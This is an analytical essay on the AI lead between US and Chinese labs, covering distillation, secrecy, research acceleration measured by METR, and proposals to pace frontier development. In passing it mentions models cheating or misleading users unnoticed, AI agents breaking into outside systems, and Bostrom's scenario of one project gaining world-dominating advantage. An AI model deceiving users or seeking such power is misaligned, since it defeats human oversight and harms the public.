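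Penalties such as sanctions could disrupt American companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models, and China could respond by restricting exports of critical minerals. Penalties would also miss some of the spread of AI capabilities, because a Chinese lab that never used Claude can learn from another Chinese lab's published model.

Interconnected suggests that letting some distillation continue could help keep a competitor behind, since a student that only copies can't pass its teacher, but it adds that hardworking students often pass theirs. The argument makes some sense for a lab that uses Claude instead of building its own data and graders, but much less for one that uses Claude to get started and then does the rest itself.

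### What secrecy costs

The most secretive policy for a company would be to build the best model and not sell it. Rivals couldn't distill the model, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its next one. American labs spend billions on compute and earn the money back through subscriptions and API fees. In the calculation above, a tenfold compute advantage adds 11 months to a lead, and keeping methods secret for half a year adds less than three. A company that gave up much of its compute budget to hide its outputs would probably shorten its lead.

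It would also lose the feedback from many users. These losses explain why companies prefer partial measures, such as hiding reasoning traces or limiting one model for a few months. Such measures let them keep selling while protecting what rivals want most.

Secrecy makes a company's safety claims harder for outsiders to check. AISI says that some safety research, including part of its own, requires access to a model's weights. Researchers who see only summaries of a model's reasoning may miss signs that it is cheating or misleading its users. Even invited evaluators face limits on what they can publish. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the pace of Anthropic's research. Outside testing is still possible when access is limited, as AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview shows.

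Secrecy slows research across the field because labs repeat one another's failed experiments. It slows the leader too, especially if its own teams aren't allowed to talk to each other. But it slows followers more as long as they have more to learn from the leader than the leader has to learn from them, so a leading company may favor secrecy even though it holds back the field as a whole.

### The nuclear comparison

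The United States kept its atomic bomb project as secret as it could, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test in July 1945. Both spying and independent work helped other countries catch up. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, which historians commonly think saved them a year or two. British scientists had worked on the American project, and after Congress cut off cooperation in 1946, they built their own bomb by 1952.

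The Soviet Union needed four years even with the bomb design in hand, mainly because it had to find uranium and build the plants that turn it into plutonium. Advanced chips play a similar role in AI. A rival that knows how to train a model still can't do it without chips, and a government can control chip exports more easily than the spread of ideas. In this respect, the nuclear case supports the view that a lead depends more on scarce resources than on secrets.

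Frontier AI differs from the atomic bomb in two ways. A country with a few working bombs had most of what it needed to deter an attack, but a company that matches the leader's January model in June is still behind. The American government also paid for the whole bomb project, so it lost no income by keeping the results secret. An equally secretive AI company would need someone else to pay for the compute that its customers pay for now.

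## What happens to a lead if research speeds up or the leader slows down?

When research speeds up, a lead of the same number of months means a larger gap in capability, because more progress happens each month. The lead also gets longer if followers can't speed up as much as the leader. When the leader slows down, each month of delay shortens its lead by a month, unless followers' progress depends on the leader's.

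### The same months, more progress

Epoch AI measured progress of 15 ECI points a year from 2024 on. At that pace, a four-month lead equals 5 points. If progress doubles to 30 points a year, a four-month lead equals 10 points, which would take eight months at the old pace. A company defending its software would then have tools twice as far ahead of an attacker's, but still only four months to install its fixes.

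Under the fixed-delay rule, the follower speeds up four months after the leader does and stays four months behind. But suppose it keeps its old pace while the leader moves *m* times as fast. If it starts *L* months behind, its lag *t* months after the leader sped up is

lag = *t* − (*t* − *L*)/*m*, once *t* is at least *L*.

Until then, the follower is still making the progress that the leader made at the old pace, so the lag stays at *L*. The table uses a starting lag of four months.

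| Months since the leader sped up | Lag if the leader is 1.4 times as fast | Lag if it is 1.9 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 8 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| 14 | 6.9 | 8.7 |
| 24 | 9.7 | 13.5 |

### The argument that the leader pulls away

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. His answer depends on how long the leader's head start is compared with the "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. If it lasts months or a few years, Bostrom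 thought either outcome was possible. A follower three to eight months behind is therefore in serious trouble only if the takeoff is short.

Bostrom described the speed of improvement with a simple ratio:

speed of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. An AI that does research adds to that effort, so each improvement can make the next one come sooner. The leader benefits first, because its researchers can use its best model before it goes on sale.

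Compute could widen the lead further. Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally good AI (Parrack, 2026, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*). The speedup is smaller than the compute advantage because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. His two figures imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so a lab would need about four times the compute to go twice as fast.

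Some trends partly fit the argument, since Anthropic may have been pulling away, but they don't show American labs in general doing so. In July 2026 scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, or 18.1 without Mythos Preview, while Moonshot was gaining 13.8. OpenAI, at 14.3, was improving more slowly than Zhipu, at 16.2.

### Bottlenecks, harder problems and shared tools

AI that speeds up only part of the work has a limited effect on the whole. A LessWrong discussion of an article by Thomas Kwa of METR considers a researcher who spends half the time coding and can't substitute code for the other work. Even if coding became instant, total output could no more than double. In general, if coding takes a share *c* of the time and AI makes it *s* times as fast,

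overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *c*) + *c*/*s*).

The formula also gives the benefit of having better tools than a rival. Suppose the leader's AI makes coding eight times as fast and the follower's makes it four times as fast. If coding is half the work, the leader speeds up 1.78-fold and the follower 1.6-fold, a difference of only 11%. If AI can speed up 90% of the work, the figures are 4.7 and 3.1, or about 50% apart. A better in-house model therefore helps a lab much more if it has automated nearly all its research. Even then, the lab needs compute to run its experiments, and faster coding doesn't shorten a month-long training run.

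Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out. If AI doubles research effort but the next improvement takes twice as much effort, progress continues at the old pace. The leader faces each harder problem first, while a follower can often see which approach solved it.

Followers can use AI for research too, either by paying for the leader's public models or by using their own, which may be nearly as good for some jobs. scaling01 put Kimi K3 level with Claude Fable 5 at optimizing GPU kernels, the low-level programs that determine how efficiently a chip does its calculations. Researchers need fast kernels to test new model designs without using much compute, so this skill helps a lab that is short of chips. If followers get each new research tool a few months after the leader, they also speed up a few months later, so the lead grows in points but not in months.

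### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence of faster research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

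Scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate is uncertain, as other methods of analysis give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

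Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the result, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That weakens the bottleneck argument for the near future. However, much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and research also involves choosing good questions and judging messy results.

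Readers can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, rivals could copy some of what makes its research faster, and part of the benefit would last only while that information stayed secret.

The speed-up may have been substantial by the summer. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

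So far, the public lag hasn't grown as one would expect if only the leader had sped up. By December 2026, about 14 months had passed since the speed-up began. A follower that started four months behind and kept its old pace would by then be almost nine months behind a leader moving 1.9 times as fast, or about seven months behind one moving 1.4 times as fast. But Raschka put the best open-weight model three months behind, so followers have probably sped up too, at least on the skills his index tests. Anthropic could still be pulling away with models it hasn't released, some of which METR took into account.

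### What Google DeepMind reported

Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). It published the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) the same month. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment.

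Google's Gemini 4 Carbon briefly led the Intelligence Index at the end of October, which would be surprising if Anthropic had doubled its pace and Google hadn't. Google may have made up the difference with compute, or Anthropic's speed-up may be smaller than METR's main estimate. The two companies also used different internal indexes, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

A few weeks later, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). This doesn't necessarily contradict the October findings. Progress can stay on trend while AI does much of the work, if the lab would have slowed down without it. But an executive's remark in an interview is weaker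 evidence than a steady index.

### If the leader slows down

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for "pacing" the frontier. Parrack uses the word to mean deliberately doing frontier research at less than full speed while still selling AI. An obvious worry is that China would catch up.

We can't tell from the measured lag what would happen if the leader slowed down, because the lag was measured while American labs were going as fast as they could. On December 1, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* that people should ask what the gap would look like if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own compute, talent and data, and a US-derived part, which comes from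 smuggled chips, distillation, training environments bought from American suppliers, spying, returning researchers, and the use of American models to speed up research.

Suppose the leader stops improving for *P* months, and a share *d* of the follower's progress stops with it. If the lead was *L* months, then

lead after the pause = *L* − (1 − *d*) × *P*,

measured in months of the follower's normal progress. The table starts from a four-month lead.

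| Share of the follower's progress that stops | Lead after a six-week pause | Lead after a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 months | Follower leads by 2 months |
| A quarter | 3.0 months | Follower leads by half a month |
| Half | 3.3 months | 1 month |
| All | 4 months | 4 months |

When the leader stops, an independent follower gains a month on it for every month of the pause, while a follower that depends completely on the leader stops too. Halving the leader's pace for a year shortens the lead as much as stopping for six months.

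However, *d* is probably smaller than the whole US-derived part. Smuggled chips still work when American labs slow down, and researchers who have returned to China keep what they know. A follower can also continue distilling models already on sale, and would run short of better models to distill only as it approached the leader's level. Even a follower that relies heavily on distillation might therefore close most of a four-month gap at nearly its usual speed, then struggle to pass the leader.

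For this reason, slowing down and cutting off access have quite different effects. tilmanr and Schaeffer think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. In the earlier rough calculation, a follower that lost a threefold benefit from distillation fell about five months further behind. If American companies could cut off that benefit, they could slow down by a similar amount without shrinking their lead over China. However, their record of stopping distillation so far gives little reason to expect that they can.

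### Slowing down with more compute

Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute, which he puts at about nine times China's. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, a November 2026 essay by Dan Wang, puts the compute advantage at about seven times and the US lead in models at six to nine months.

By Parrack's figures, an American lab could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with about 29% of its own compute (1/3.5). It would then work at about 53% of its full speed (1/1.9) without losing any more of its lead. It could use the remaining compute for safety research or serving customers. He adds that slowing down may delay a lab less than it seems, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months.

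The calculation assumes that both labs have equally good AI and that they work separately. Parrack considers the objection that China could pool its compute when the United States can't. If four equal Chinese labs pooled theirs, they would have slightly more compute than one American lab, and that lab could no longer slow down without losing ground. He also acknowledges that a compute advantage won't protect the lead in models if China can distill the models or steal their weights and methods. He sees this as another reason to slow down, because the labs need time to improve their security.

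The compute argument doesn't apply to an American lab that slows down alone, because its closest rivals also have a lot of compute. If Anthropic stopped completely, it would lose close to a month relative to OpenAI and Google for every month it was stopped.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that AI companies need to slow down enough to develop AI safely, though he considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said the delay wasn't a response to an incident. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier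 companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks the effect is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he reports that the group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days in the arrival of dangerous capabilities. He suspects this is slightly too low, but a six-week delay in pretraining is still much less than a six-week pause in research. Anthropic's researchers can keep running smaller experiments, improving their methods and post-training existing models, so much of what they learn by January will be ready for the new training run.

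Amodei and Lifland are also measuring different things. Anthropic's next model may well reach customers six weeks late. That is most of the 51 days Cloutier and colleagues found between frontier releases, so Anthropic could miss roughly one turn in first place. A delay of two or three days would hardly matter to its lead over the Chinese labs, and even a full six-week pause would use up less than half of a four-month lead.

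The AI Futures Project expects more from a waiting period, during which a lab can't use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day wait, and Amodei suggests that the law should require perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The project modeled how much each rule would delay two milestones, but its median estimates are very uncertain.

| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
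|---|---|---|
| 14 days, applied throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

A wait applies to each new model, so its effects can add up, unlike those of a single late training run. The longer rule's 3.5 to 5 months is about as long as many estimates of the current lag, so it could use up most of the American lead if China were unaffected. The wait may also leave a loophole, because if a lab sold its new model during that time, a Chinese competitor could use it for research before the lab itself was allowed to.

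Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than any American lead. He would rather the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead, while the United States tried to slow China down too.
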